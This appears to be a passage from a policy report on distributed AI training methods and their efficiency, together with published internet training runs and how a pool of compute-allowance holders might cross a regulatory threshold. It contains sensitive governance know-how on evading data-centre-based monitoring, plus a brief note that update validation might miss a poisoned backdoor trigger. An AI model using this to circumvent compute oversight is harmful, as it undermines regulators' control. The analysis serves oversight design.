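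Experiments differ on how much compression training can tolerate. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) cut the outer gradients of a 500-million-parameter model from 32 bits per value to 4 without any loss of quality. Setting some of the values to zero instead did noticeably worse, especially when they chose the values at random. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) tested 4 bits or fewer on a 2-billion-parameter model. The loss on unseen text rose by 0.09% with 4 bits, 32% with 2 bits and 83% with 1 bit.

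Simple rounding therefore seems to stop working somewhere below 4 bits, and larger savings need sparsification or more elaborate schemes. Epoch AI describes an earlier method, CocktailSGD, that combined quantisation and sparsification to fine-tune models of up to 20 billion parameters. SparseLoCo combines both techniques with DiLoCo, and Covenant AI used it to train Covenant-72B. The 100-fold figure is thus plausible for a pool, but partners would have to check how much model quality they lose.

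### Sending while computing

DiLoCo reduces the total traffic between sites but not the peak. Every *H* steps, each site still sends a change for every parameter, and the chips wait while it does. For the 70-billion-parameter model, sending the changes uncompressed pauses training for 19 minutes after every round. Streaming DiLoCo removes most of the waiting.

It divides the model into fragments of a few layers each and synchronises them in turn. With two fragments and an interval of 100 steps, the sites might synchronise one at steps 100, 200 and 300 and the other at steps 150, 250 and 350. Each fragment still trains for 100 steps between its synchronisations, but no exchange involves more than half the model. The sites also keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the averaged fragment arrives a few steps later, each site blends it with its own version, which has changed in the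 meantime:

new fragment = α × own version + (1 − α) × shared version

Here α is a mixing weight, and at 0.5 the two versions count equally. Finally, the sites send each value in 4 bits.

Douillard and colleagues trained models of 35 million to 4 billion parameters this way, usually with only two replicas. Their most realistic comparison used a model with 1 billion parameters, 250 billion tokens of text and an interval of 100 steps between synchronisations. By their figures, ordinary data-parallel training would take 1,097 hours on a 1 Gbit/s link, and Streaming DiLoCo would take 8.75 hours. On an infinitely fast link, training would take 6.75 hours. Streaming DiLoCo exchanged 400 times fewer bits because it synchronised a hundred times less often and sent a quarter as many bits per value. Both models ended with the same loss. The streaming model scored slightly better on two tests of everyday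 reasoning and about two points worse on a set of school science questions.

For larger models, Douillard and colleagues relied on a simulation, covering 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters. It suggests that sites could keep their chips busy 95% of the time with links of 1 to 5 Gbit/s, whereas data-parallel training would need 100 to 300 Gbit/s. The simulation includes only the links between data centres, not delays inside them.

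A short calculation shows why the model's size matters so little. Sites can hide the sending entirely if each step's share of the traffic takes no longer than the step's computing. If *v* is the number of bits per value, *S* the speed of the cluster in FLOP/s and *B* the number of tokens each site processes per step, the link has to carry

(*v*/*H*) × *S*/(6*B*) bits per second.

The bandwidth needed does not depend on the number of parameters, because a larger model has larger updates but each training step also takes proportionally longer. In the reference case, with 4 bits per parameter, synchronisation every 100 steps and 4 million tokens per step, each site needs about 1.7 Gbit/s in each direction. Many businesses can buy such a connection. A cluster ten times as fast would need ten times the bandwidth unless it also used larger batches or synchronised less often.

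Douillard and colleagues recommend limiting overlap to five steps of training before the shared fragment arrives, since longer delays make the model worse and save little time. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), a separate team rebuilt the overlap without dividing the model into fragments, after checking details with the original researchers. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model became unstable, and training collapsed after about 900 steps with their own settings and about 500 with the published ones. Overlapping also saved almost no time at low bandwidth. They concluded that the fragments are crucial to stability, so a pool probably could not use one part of the method without the rest.

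### Slow, failed and mixed hardware

Independent holders are unlikely to have identical chips, and some will have breakdowns or leave the run. In both DiLoCo and its streaming version, sites normally wait for each other at every synchronisation, so the run goes only as fast as its slowest site. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google published in April 2026, removes this dependence on the slowest site.

Each site trains continuously and sends fragments of its model to a central synchroniser. The synchroniser runs on ordinary processors rather than AI chips, because it only combines updates and sends back the results. It can combine updates as soon as a minimum number of sites, which can be just one, have sent theirs, but it usually waits briefly for others. It weights each site's update based on how much text the site has processed since its last one. A site that has broken down gets a weight of zero,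 and when it returns it copies the latest parameters from another site.

The synchroniser also averages the lengths and directions of the sites' updates separately, then combines the two. The Decoupled DiLoCo team did this because they found that updates from different sites are almost perpendicular, which makes their plain average much shorter than any of them. If the updates are of equal length, the average shrinks by a factor of √*M*, where *M* is the number of sites, so with twenty sites it would have only 22% of the original length. For a model trained on 16 sites, the new method raised the average score on text tests from 52.7 to 54.5 and on image tests from 28.2 to 33.6.

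To test resilience, the team simulated chip failures in a cluster of 1.2 million chips. It assumed that each chip fails once a year on average, so a chip somewhere in the cluster would fail about every 26 seconds. With eight independent groups of chips, the cluster spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for a data-parallel system that could drop failed chips and carry on. A model with 5 billion parameters, trained under these simulated failures, scored about the same as one trained by the data-parallel method. The real runs used only thousands of chips, and the largest model in the experiments had 9 billion parameters.

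In a separate test of mixed hardware, four of eight groups used one generation of Google's AI chips and four used another. The slowest group ran 18% behind the fastest, and the team added further random delays. When every group had to wait for the others, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. Letting the synchroniser proceed without waiting raised this to 100%, but the average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7 because the synchroniser often used only one group's work. A short waiting period brought the score back to 37.0 and kept the chips fully busy.

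Sites could also join temporarily. In a test with a 2-billion-parameter model, the team quadrupled the number of groups for part of the run while keeping total compute fixed. Training took 62% of the normal time, compared with 80% for data-parallel training with the same extra chips.

Not all the results are good. After fine-tuning, a 5-billion-parameter model trained with Decoupled DiLoCo did worse than its data-parallel counterpart on a knowledge test (18.6 against 21.4) but much better on school mathematics (35.4 against 23.8). The Decoupled DiLoCo team also notes that other researchers, using their own version of DiLoCo, got a worse model than from ordinary training.

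For a regulator, the tolerance for missing sites matters as much as the speed. A run like this would continue if inspectors closed one partner's site, and it would lose little more than that partner's compute. The central synchroniser is a weaker point, since it holds the shared parameters and receives everyone's updates. It also logs which updates arrived and when, so the team can replay a run exactly. Without the log, nobody could repeat the run to check what the partners had declared, because the order in which updates arrive depends on network delays.

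### The memory limit

In all the methods so far, every site trains a full copy of the model, so each site's chips must have enough memory for it. Besides each parameter, they must store two numbers that AdamW keeps for it, a running average of its gradients and another of their squares. At 4 bytes each, these three numbers take 12 bytes per parameter, or 1.2 terabytes for a model with 100 billion parameters.

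DiLoCo also stores the last shared version of the parameters and the outer momentum, which raises memory use by two-thirds, to 20 bytes per parameter. Douillard and colleagues point out that Streaming DiLoCo can avoid most of this increase on the AI chips. A site needs the extra numbers there only for the fragment it is synchronising, and can keep the rest in the cheaper memory of ordinary processors. For the 100-billion-parameter model, the increase on the AI chips is then about 2%.

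The holders in the reference case would have enough memory. At 20 tokens per parameter and six operations per parameter per token, training a model with *N* parameters takes 120*N*² FLOP. The full pool's 10^26 FLOP would suit a model of about 900 billion parameters, which needs about 11 terabytes of memory. A thousand H100s, with 80 gigabytes each, have 80 terabytes.

Memory limits the model's size when clusters are as small as the 16 H100s that some proposals would allow. Those chips have 1.28 terabytes in total, enough for about 107 billion parameters in this form if they store nothing else. Twenty such clusters could perform 10^25 FLOP in a year. For that much compute, the rule of thumb suggests a model of nearly 290 billion parameters, which needs 3.5 terabytes.

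The owners of such clusters could still store numbers less precisely or move some of them to ordinary memory, losing some accuracy or speed. They could also train a smaller model on more text than the rule suggests. Training a 107-billion-parameter model on about 150 tokens per parameter would take 10^25 FLOP, and the 1-billion-parameter model in the Streaming DiLoCo tests trained on as many as 250 tokens per parameter. A low limit on clusters would therefore make a pool's model smaller and somewhat less capable for its compute, but it would not rule the pool out.

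### Splitting one model across sites

Partners can avoid the memory limit if each site holds only part of the model. In pipeline parallelism, each site holds some of the layers and passes its results to the next site, and the gradients then travel back through the sites. This happens for every batch, so the sites have to exchange data throughout training.

Other ways of dividing a model work even less well over long distances. In tensor parallelism, several chips share the arithmetic within a single layer and, according to Epoch AI, must exchange results after every one or two matrix multiplications. Developers therefore use it only over very fast local links.

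*SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) showed why a pipeline can still work over a slow connection. A layer mainly multiplies large tables of numbers. For tables with *n* rows and *n* columns, the number of operations grows with *n*³, while the data to pass on grows only with *n*². Doubling the width of the layers makes the computing take eight times as long and the sending four times, so the chips spend a smaller share of their time waiting. The researchers call this the square-cube law.

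In tests on connections of 500 megabits per second, chips that held very small layers were busy 18% of the time, and chips that held layers as wide as GPT-3's were busy 82% of the time. A delay of 100 milliseconds for a message and its reply, typical of sites on different continents, lowered the figure for the GPT-3-sized layers to 60%.

SWARM runs such a pipeline on unreliable machines. Several machines serve each stage, and the software sends each small batch to one of them, choosing faster machines more often. If a machine disappears, others at the same stage take over its work. Every few minutes, a machine from the least busy stage moves to the busiest one and downloads the parameters it needs. In a simulation based on 32 hours of real machine arrivals and departures, this rebalancing kept the system at 96% of its best possible speed, compared with 83% without it.

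In their main experiment, Ryabinin and colleagues spent about four weeks training a language model on 400 cheap cloud machines that the provider could withdraw at any time. Each machine had one low-powered Nvidia T4 chip. The model learned at about the same rate per step as one trained on 128 faster A100 chips with data parallelism. It had only 1 billion separate parameters but reused the same layers many times, so it took as much computing as an ordinary model with 13 billion.

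Reusing layers also reduced the traffic, which makes the result less impressive. In speed tests on the same kind of network, the T4 machines reached 92% of their ideal speed with the reused layers and only 46% with an ordinary design. For the faster A100s, the figures were 66% and 32%. A holder with modern chips would therefore waste a larger share of its chips' capacity than a volunteer with old ones, unless it reduced the traffic further. Epoch AI reports that Pluralis Research, a start-up, has cut the data passed between layers by a factor of up to 100 and used the method to train a model with 8 billion parameters.

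Partners can also combine the two approaches. A few partners with good links between them could split one replica, and several such groups could synchronise with each other by DiLoCo. Small clusters could then train a model too large for any one of them.

Splitting the model also leaves each site with only its own layers when training ends. Someone has to collect all the parts before anyone can use the model, and the partners must agree beforehand who that will be.

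## Which distributed runs have been done, and how large

Large companies have trained models across a few of their own very big data centres, linked by dedicated fibre so that the sites can synchronise at every step. Start-ups and volunteers have done far smaller runs on many small clusters linked over the public internet, relying on low-communication methods such as DiLoCo. Like a pool, these internet runs bring together many independent owners, but the largest well-documented one used only about a tenth of one allowance in the reference case.

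### A few very large sites

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025) is the most detailed public plan for a training run across large sites, although nobody has attempted it. Epoch AI expected the largest training clusters to need 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, more than the biggest American power station can produce. The plan would spread the run across data centres, each near a gas-fired plant with spare capacity in the eastern United States, and connect them with 4,800 km of fibre.

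Accounts differ on the number of sites because the subtitle gives "a dozen" while the text and the cost estimate use 23. The correct number is 23. The appendix lists 23 plants, each with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, for a total of 10.03 gigawatts. The twelve largest would supply only about 6.3 gigawatts.

The 23 sites would hold about 3.7 million Nvidia chips. At 30% of peak speed, these would perform 5×10^28 FLOP in 100 days. That is about 100 times the compute used to train xAI's Grok 4, whose training run Epoch AI considered the largest at the time, and 500 times what all twenty holders in the reference case could do together.

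The sites would use ordinary data parallelism, which puts a heavy burden on the network. Epoch AI's calculation has four parts.

1. The model trains on 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion, which makes about 1.8 million steps. To finish in 100 days, the sites have to complete each step in about 4.8 seconds.
2. If synchronisation may add at most 5% to the training time, each exchange has to take less than about 250 milliseconds.
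3. A signal needs 24 milliseconds to travel through 4,800 km of fibre, and the switches along the way add very little.
4. The model has 72 trillion parameters, so one update at 16 bits per value is about 1.1 petabits (a petabit is a million gigabits). A link of 6 petabits per second between neighbouring sites sends this in about 190 milliseconds, and the whole exchange takes about 220.

MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, carries 200 terabits per second, a thirtieth of what each of these links would need. Epoch AI still estimated that the network would cost only about $410 million, with $290 million for fibre and $120 million for switches. That is less than 1% of the roughly $90 billion needed to build the data centres, and the servers would cost another $150 billion.

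The weakest assumption is probably the batch size. Epoch AI extrapolated its figure of 1.1 billion tokens from much smaller runs, and DeepSeek-V3's largest training batch was 63 million tokens. With batches of 63 million tokens, each step would last about 0.27 seconds, and the signal's travel time through the fibre alone would take up 9% of that. The developer would then have to choose sites closer together, synchronise less often or send more of the data while the chips are computing.

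Epoch AI concludes that spreading a training run over several sites is feasible, but expects developers to enlarge single sites first and use several only when they need more than about 10 gigawatts. Long links add points of failure, and builders would need permits from several states. A single site can also run training methods that need more communication than any long-distance network could carry. However, grid operators take more than 55 months to process a request for over 200 megawatts, and utilities are reluctant to build for one enormous customer, which favors using several sites.

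A pool would spread its training across sites because its chips belong to different owners, perhaps in different countries, rather than because of power limits. By Epoch AI's figures for power per chip, one holder's cluster in the reference case would draw less than 10 megawatts, so all twenty could easily fit on one site.

Such a pool would also need a much smaller network. Suppose the twenty holders train the 900-billion-parameter model that suits their total compute, in batches of 63 million tokens. Each step would take their chips about 17 seconds, so links of about 17 terabits per second, about a twelfth of MAREA's capacity, would keep each exchange within the same 5% limit, ignoring signal delay. A group of governments could perhaps lease or build such links, but twenty universities would have to use low-communication methods.

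Developers have disclosed little about real training runs across data centres. Epoch AI reports that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between several nearby buildings. It guesses that the run used two to four buildings and between 5×10^25 and 5×10^26 FLOP. In May 2025, Nvidia tested a similar method on a model with 340 billion parameters, using two data centres 1,000 km apart. Microsoft has described a network of AI data centres meant "to enable large-scale distributed training across multiple, geographically diverse Azure regions", but this description doesn't report a finished run. Google's paper on Decoupled DiLoCo is the fullest 2026 account by a developer, but it covers only small models and simulations.

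Experts also disagree about which runs to count. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025), a survey of the field, treats Meta's Llama 3 as decentralised training within one organisation, because Meta used interconnected clusters and a scheduler that works across them. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) uses the largest Llama 3 model, trained on 16,384 H100s, as an example of conventional training in a single cluster. A regulator who asked companies to declare their "distributed" runs without defining the word would get inconsistent answers.

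### Many small contributors over the internet

Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 was the first language model with 10 billion parameters to be trained over the internet. It trained on 1 trillion tokens over 42 days in October and November 2024, according to *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024). Thirty companies and individuals contributed servers with eight H100s each. The run began with four servers and reached 14, or 112 chips, in up to eight data centres in North America, Europe and Asia.

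The servers trained separately for 100 steps, which took about 38 minutes, and then exchanged their updates at 8 bits per value. The median exchange took 103 seconds when all the servers were in the United States, 382 seconds when some were in Europe, and 469 seconds when some were also in Asia, so the chips were computing 96%, 86% and 83% of the time, respectively.

INTELLECT-1's quality was ordinary for its size. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, it scored 37.5%. Two Meta models trained in the usual way on the same number of tokens scored 35.1% (7 billion parameters) and 46.9% (13 billion). On HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible ending for a short passage, INTELLECT-1 scored 72.3%, below both. The models trained on different mixtures of text, so these gaps do not measure how training across distant sites affected quality. Epoch AI, using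 a combined index of many tests, placed INTELLECT-1 level with Qwen2.5-Coder, a model from the same period that used a similar amount of compute but had only 1.5 billion parameters.

Another start-up, Nous Research, followed with Consilience, a model with 40 billion parameters trained by approved participants. Despite the larger size, a checkpoint from its first run scored 24.2% on MMLU after 1.2 trillion tokens, about the same as guessing at random among four answers.

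*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) is a much stronger result. The model has 72.7 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or about 4.8×10^23 FLOP at six operations per parameter per token. Anyone with suitable hardware could join without approval, and at least 70 participants did over the run. Up to 20 contributed to each round, with an average of 16.9. Each needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, so the run was open to well-equipped organisations rather than to people with a computer at home. Bittensor, a blockchain network with its own cryptocurrency, provided the system for coordinating and rewarding participants.

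The participants used SparseLoCo. In every block of 4,096 values, each participant sent only the 64 largest, with 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This comes to 896 bits per block instead of 131,072 at full precision, a 146-fold compression. Because they also synchronised only every 30 steps, they sent about 4,400 times less data than if they had exchanged full updates at every step. In each round they computed for 20 minutes and spent an average of 70 seconds on everything else, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time.

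The bandwidth that Lidin and colleagues report is hard to reconcile with those 70 seconds. Each compressed update is about 2 gigabytes, so downloading 19 of them at the stated limit of 500 megabits per second would take about ten minutes. Finishing in 70 seconds needs more than 4 gigabits per second, so either the participants had faster connections or the limit was meant to be in megabytes per second. An inspector who used the published figure to estimate such a run's traffic could be wrong by a factor of eight.

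Lidin and colleagues compared their model with earlier models trained over the internet and with two models of similar size trained in ordinary data centres. Scores are the percentage of questions answered correctly, without worked examples in the prompt. ARC-Challenge is a set of school science questions.

| Model | Where it trained | Tokens | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
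| Covenant-72B | Internet | 1.1 trillion | 67.1 | 56.8 | 80.6 |
| K2 Diamond, 65 billion parameters | One cluster | 1.4 trillion | 65.5 | 53.8 | 82.9 |
| LLaMA-2, 70 billion parameters | One cluster | 2 trillion | 65.6 | 57.4 | 84.3 |
| INTELLECT-1, 10 billion parameters | Internet | 1 trillion | 32.7 | 44.8 | 70.3 |
| Consilience, 40 billion parameters | Internet | 1.2 trillion | 24.2 | 31.1 | 63.7 |

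Covenant-72B roughly matches the two conventional models after training on fewer tokens, but its lead on MMLU depends on a short final phase. For about the last 1% of its tokens, the developers switched to better data, including instructions, code and mathematics. Before the switch, the model scored 62.5% on MMLU, about three points behind the other two. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't controlled, since the models differ in data and training recipe as well as in where they were trained. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, so matching it in 2026 leaves Covenant-72B well behind the best models of that year.

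Internet runs since then have been smaller or harder to assess. Pluralis Research trained Pluralis-8B over 40 days with 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards. The model has 8.6 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens, so the run used about 2.6×10^22 FLOP, less than INTELLECT-1. By one measure, the run was 63% as efficient as a conventional run on H100s. Each contributor received only one of the model's seven consecutive parts, so none ever had the whole model. However, Pluralis saved copies of the model during the run, so the company could presumably assemble it.

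0G Labs (2026), a cryptocurrency company, said in a press release soon after Covenant-72B that it had trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025, using 1 gigabit per second connections and technology developed with China Mobile. The size of a run also depends on the number of training tokens, and this model would need about 750 billion to match Covenant-72B's compute. 0G Labs also said it was training the model again in public and would then release its weights and test results. Until outsiders can examine that version, Covenant-72B has the better claim to be the largest internet run.

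| Run | Published | Who took part | Training compute | Share of one reference-case allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | December 2024 | 30 approved contributors | 6×10^22 FLOP | 1.2% |
| Consilience, first run | 2025 | Approved participants | 2.9×10^23 FLOP | 6% |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | At least 70, open to all | 4.8×10^23 FLOP | 10% |
| Pluralis-8B | July 2026 | 330 machines, open to all | 2.6×10^22 FLOP | 0.5% |

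Unlike these pre-training runs, INTELLECT-2, also from Prime Intellect, did reinforcement learning over the internet. It started from QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion parameters, and trained it on 285,000 problems in mathematics and programming (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025). Volunteers' machines, more than 800 according to Epoch AI, generated attempted solutions, and the company's own cluster updated the parameters. The volunteers' machines did about 4.5 times as many FLOP as the cluster.

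After each update, the cluster sent 62 gigabytes of new parameters to every volunteer machine, which took 14 minutes on average. The developers kept this delay from holding up training by letting the volunteers work with parameters two updates old. In a test on a smaller model, using parameters four updates old did no visible harm. In the shorter of the two main experiments, the volunteers returned enough checked attempts for the next update about 22 minutes after each broadcast. The cluster's own work took about as long, so its chips were idle only briefly.

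Jaghouar and colleagues report that the trained model improved on QwQ-32B and that the share of problems it solved rose during training. They also hoped to teach the model to think for a requested length of time, but the runs took only two weeks in total, which was too short for that. The runs are a good demonstration that volunteers can do most of the computing in reinforcement learning, but they are weak evidence about training a model from scratch, since another developer had already done the pre-training.

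### The gap to the frontier

In a December 2025 review, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used between 6×10^22 and 6×10^23 FLOP, about 1,000 times less than Grok 4. The compute used in the largest internet runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while that of frontier runs was growing about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up around the middle of 2031.

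Covenant-72B, three months later, fell well short of that trend. It used about eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, which had finished 16 months earlier. Growth of 20-fold a year would have produced a run more than 50 times as large. The actual increase works out to a little under fivefold a year, about the same as at the frontier, so the gap has not been closing. If the newest models used close to 10^27 FLOP, as Bornstein and Bedi estimate, the gap is about 2,000-fold. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, and one large project could change it. But the early growth started from tiny volunteer experiments and was unlikely to last.

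Epoch AI credited Templar, the network that trained Covenant-72B, with 9×10^17 FLOP/s, about 300 times less than the largest data centres. The run itself seems to have averaged much less, 6×10^16 FLOP/s. This assumes that its 6,190 rounds of about 21 minutes ran back to back, which would have taken roughly three months.

Epoch AI's doubts are about the supply of chips, not the training methods. It estimated that heavier compression would have let INTELLECT-1's contributors train a model eight times as large, with 64 times the compute. Sending data while computing could then double the model's size again and quadruple the compute. Together these changes would bring the run to about 1.5×10^25 FLOP, above the danger line in the reference case. Epoch AI warns that nobody has tested all the techniques together at that scale and that each reduces quality somewhat.

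To estimate how many chips volunteers could gather, Epoch AI looked at other shared computing projects. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins for medical research, peaked at 2.43×10^18 FLOP/s, enough for about 2×10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The Bitcoin network uses about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a run of 3×10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI concluded that the largest distributed training networks could grow between 30-fold and 3,000-fold, but probably wouldn't match the frontier this decade. The upper figure rests on the very generous assumption that AI training could attract as much money as Bitcoin.

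This reasoning doesn't limit a pool of allowance holders in the same way, because the holders already have chips. Three holders in the reference case would together run faster than Folding@home at its peak. All twenty would sustain 2×10^19 FLOP/s, more than 300 times Covenant-72B's average. That is far more than any published low-communication run or anything demonstrated over the internet, but much less than companies already use within their own networks. The smallest pools that cross the line, with two or three holders, would need more than 20 times the compute of Covenant-72B.

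Volunteer networks also matter to regulators because, as Epoch AI points out, many proposals for monitoring AI assume that training needs a few large data centres. If volunteers can train a model of a given size without a large data centre, rules that rely on watching data centres cannot control models of that size. At present, this affects only models far below any of the limits proposed for international agreements.

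### Bad updates and missing contributors

Anyone running an open network has to expect some contributors to send useless or harmful work. Their hardware may be faulty, they may copy other people's updates to collect a reward without computing anything, or they may want to damage the model. Early volunteer projects avoided this problem by choosing their members. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) reviews one in which volunteers with consumer hardware finished a job in 22 days that would have taken a server with eight professional chips more than three months. Its organisers admitted only people on an approved list and assumed that every gradient was correct.

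Covenant-72B had no such list and relied on a scoring system called Gauntlet. In each round, a program called the validator tests a sample of the submitted updates. It measures the model's loss on a small amount of text before and after applying an update, and gives higher scores to updates that reduce the loss more. Each participant is assigned text to train on. If an update helps more on random text than on the assigned text, the participant has probably copied someone else's work and receives a negative score. Because a single round is a noisy test, the validator keeps a running ranking, and it picks up to 20 updates for the shared model. The software then scales the updates towards a typical size so that no single one can dominate the average.

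Open participation uses extra compute. On average, 24.4 participants submitted an update in each round and 16.9 had theirs accepted, so about 30% of the submitted work did not enter the model. The organisers kept a few more participants than they needed, to replace anyone who dropped out. Under a system of compute allowances, the rejected work would still have counted against each participant's allowance.

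Gauntlet's tests reward updates that make the model better at predicting ordinary text, so they would probably not catch an update that did this and also taught the model a harmful response to a rare phrase.

Cheating is easier to catch in reinforcement learning, because checking an attempt takes much less work than writing it. Volunteers in INTELLECT-2 had to send a fingerprint of the model's internal values with each attempt. A trusted computer then ran the text through the correct model and compared the fingerprints, which exposes volunteers who secretly use a smaller or altered model. This check was up to 100 times faster than writing the text, and producing the fingerprints slowed the volunteers by only about 1%. The system also chose each machine's problems, so nobody could pick the easy ones, and expelled machines whose work failed the checks.

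Contributors who drop out are another problem, and even runs with a single owner are interrupted often. The training of Meta's largest Llama 3 model stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours, and the operators restarted it each time from a saved copy. Runs over the internet need software that keeps training when a contributor leaves. In INTELLECT-1, each server sent a signal every two seconds, and the others continued without it if they received no signal for six seconds. This worked when servers left one at a time, but when four of twelve left at once, the developers had to go back to a saved copy.

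Pluralis-8B had more turnover, with 669 arrivals and 607 departures in 40 days. Its software, like SWARM, routes work around failed machines. In tests with a smaller model, training suffered only when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in the averaging, and it recovered once the software removed the failing machines.

Most of these open systems still rely on central control. In Pluralis-8B, a single program controlled which machines could join and how quickly, and checked that they ran the right software. Prime Intellect ran the coordinating servers for INTELLECT-2. Covenant AI, the start-up behind Covenant-72B, later left Bittensor after a dispute over central control. According to BTC-ECHO's German news report *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor*, the start-up's founder dismissed the network as "decentralisation theatre" and accused one of Bittensor's founders of controlling it.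 Bittensor's currency fell by about 18%. Nobody had independently confirmed the accusations when the report appeared.

Holders who pool their allowances under a contract face much less of this. They know who their partners are, and the contract can set the hardware, software, working hours, maintenance schedule and penalties for leaving. They can inspect each other's sites and keep records of each update, so a partner who sends bad work risks a lawsuit or losing its share in the model. So they don't have to discard a third of the work to keep out cheats. A few tests of each update that need little compute would still make sense, mainly to catch faulty chips.

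Contracts work less well between governments that distrust each other, since no court can easily force a state to keep its chips running. Sabotage would also be a more serious worry among rivals than among paid volunteers. If one partner left, a pool of twenty equal partners would lose a twentieth of its compute, while a pool of three would lose a third. Losing a third of its compute forced the INTELLECT-1 run to go back to a saved copy.

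## How much of the pooled compute is lost

Partners bound by a contract can avoid most of the waste that open networks suffer, but their chips will usually still achieve less than the same chips in one data centre. If *N* holders each contribute an allowance *A*, the pool's effective compute is

effective compute = *N* × *A* × η

Here η is the share of the pooled compute that is not lost by distributing the training (in the formulas for local SGD, the same letter stood for the learning rate). If η is 0.5, the pool's model is as good as one that a single site could train with half as many operations. The pool needs *T*/(*A*η) holders to reach a threshold *T*. In the reference case *T* is twice *A*, so the pool needs 2/η holders to break even.

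The value of η also depends on how the regulator measures an allowance. If an allowance is a number of FLOP, chips waiting for a slow link delay the run but use none of the allowance, so the only loss comes from operations that contribute less to training than they would at a single site. If an allowance is a number of chips for a year, idle time is lost too. For example, if a pool's chips compute 90% of the time and each operation is worth 60% of what it would be at a single site, η is 0.6 under the first kind of allowance and 0.54 under the second.

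### Why operations count for less

When sites synchronise infrequently, their models drift apart, which makes the average of their updates less useful. In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) split the training of a 178-million-parameter model among eight workers, each standing for a site. Lengthening the interval between synchronisations from 30 steps to 240 raised the loss by 2%, from 2.950 to 3.008.

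Synchronising more often loses less compute but needs faster links. Charles, Teston and colleagues at Google simulated this trade-off in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. Data-parallel training of a model with 405 billion parameters needs a 126.5 Gbit/s link to keep chips busy just half the time. DiLoCo needs 2 Gbit/s if the sites synchronise every 100 steps, and 0.7 Gbit/s if they synchronise every 300.

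Compression seems to add little to the compute lost by pooling. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) compared SparseLoCo with uncompressed DiLoCo on a 512-million-parameter model. DiLoCo's training loss rose from 2.81 with eight sites to 2.87 with 16 and 2.93 with 32, and SparseLoCo had a lower loss even though it left many of the values unsent. On a 2-billion-parameter model with 16 sites, sending one value in 16 also gave a lower loss than sending them all. These comparisons are with DiLoCo, so they don't show that a compressed pool matches a single site.

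The number of sites matters more. Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026), in *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, trace much of the damage to optimising before averaging. Data-parallel training averages the sites' gradients first, but in DiLoCo each site's optimiser processes its own gradient before any averaging. That gradient comes from a smaller batch, so it is noisier. AdamW divides each parameter's step by an estimate of how large its gradient usually is, and the noise distorts this division in ways that later averaging doesn't undo.

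Belilovsky and colleagues tested this by making the sites average their parameters after every step, which left them no time to drift apart. With 64 sites and a 178-million-parameter model, the final loss with AdamW was still 9.6% higher than with data-parallel training. Averaging every 30 steps raised the gap to 11%, so drift between sites explained only a small part of it in this test.

Better software recovers much of the lost compute. With 96 sites and a 512-million-parameter model, the model's loss was 12% above the data-parallel result with AdamW, 4.4% above it with SOAP and 2.1% above it with SPlus. SOAP and SPlus are newer optimisers that even out the noise in each site's update. The 2.1% figure compares SPlus with data-parallel training that also used SPlus. Against the best single-site run, which used SOAP, the loss with SPlus was 3.9% higher. Horoi and colleagues instead changed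 how the sites combine their updates, so that a few strong directions no longer dominate the average. With 128 workers, this cut the gap to data-parallel training from 16.5% to 9.7%.

### Models too small for their compute

A pool can also waste compute when its sites have too little memory for a model of the right size. Under the Chinchilla rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, a model with *P* parameters takes 120*P*² FLOP to train, so the right model size grows with the square root of the compute budget.

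If memory keeps the model below this size, the pool can only spend the rest of its compute on more text, which researchers call over-training. The multiple is

λ = budget / (120*P*²)

and a λ of 1 means the recommended amount of text. Because *P* appears squared, a model a third of the right size has a λ of 9. A pool with 10^26 FLOP, the total in the reference case, would ideally train about 900 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens. If its sites could hold only 300 billion parameters, it would need 56 trillion tokens, nearly four times as many as DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion, to use up its compute. It would learn less from each additional trillion, and might run out of good text first.

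Charles and colleagues tested whether over-training also makes distributed training less efficient. They trained models on 1, 4 and 16 times the recommended amount of text, using DiLoCo with one, two and four sites as well as ordinary data-parallel training. On a logarithmic chart of loss against compute, the lines for all these methods ran nearly parallel. Model size and the amount of text affected the loss far more than the choice of method. A memory limit would therefore reduce a pool's efficiency about as much as a single site's. Companies often over-train on purpose because smaller models are cheaper to run, so this might be acceptable for a pool that planned to serve many users.

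### The scaling-law experiments

In Douillard and colleagues' first DiLoCo experiments, larger groups of sites used more compute in total, which makes it hard to tell how much was wasted. Charles and colleagues kept the total the same however many sites took part. They trained each model on 20 tokens per parameter and divided every batch among the sites, which synchronised every 30 steps. They tested seven model sizes from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with one, two, four or eight sites, and searched for the best learning rates and batch size in each case.

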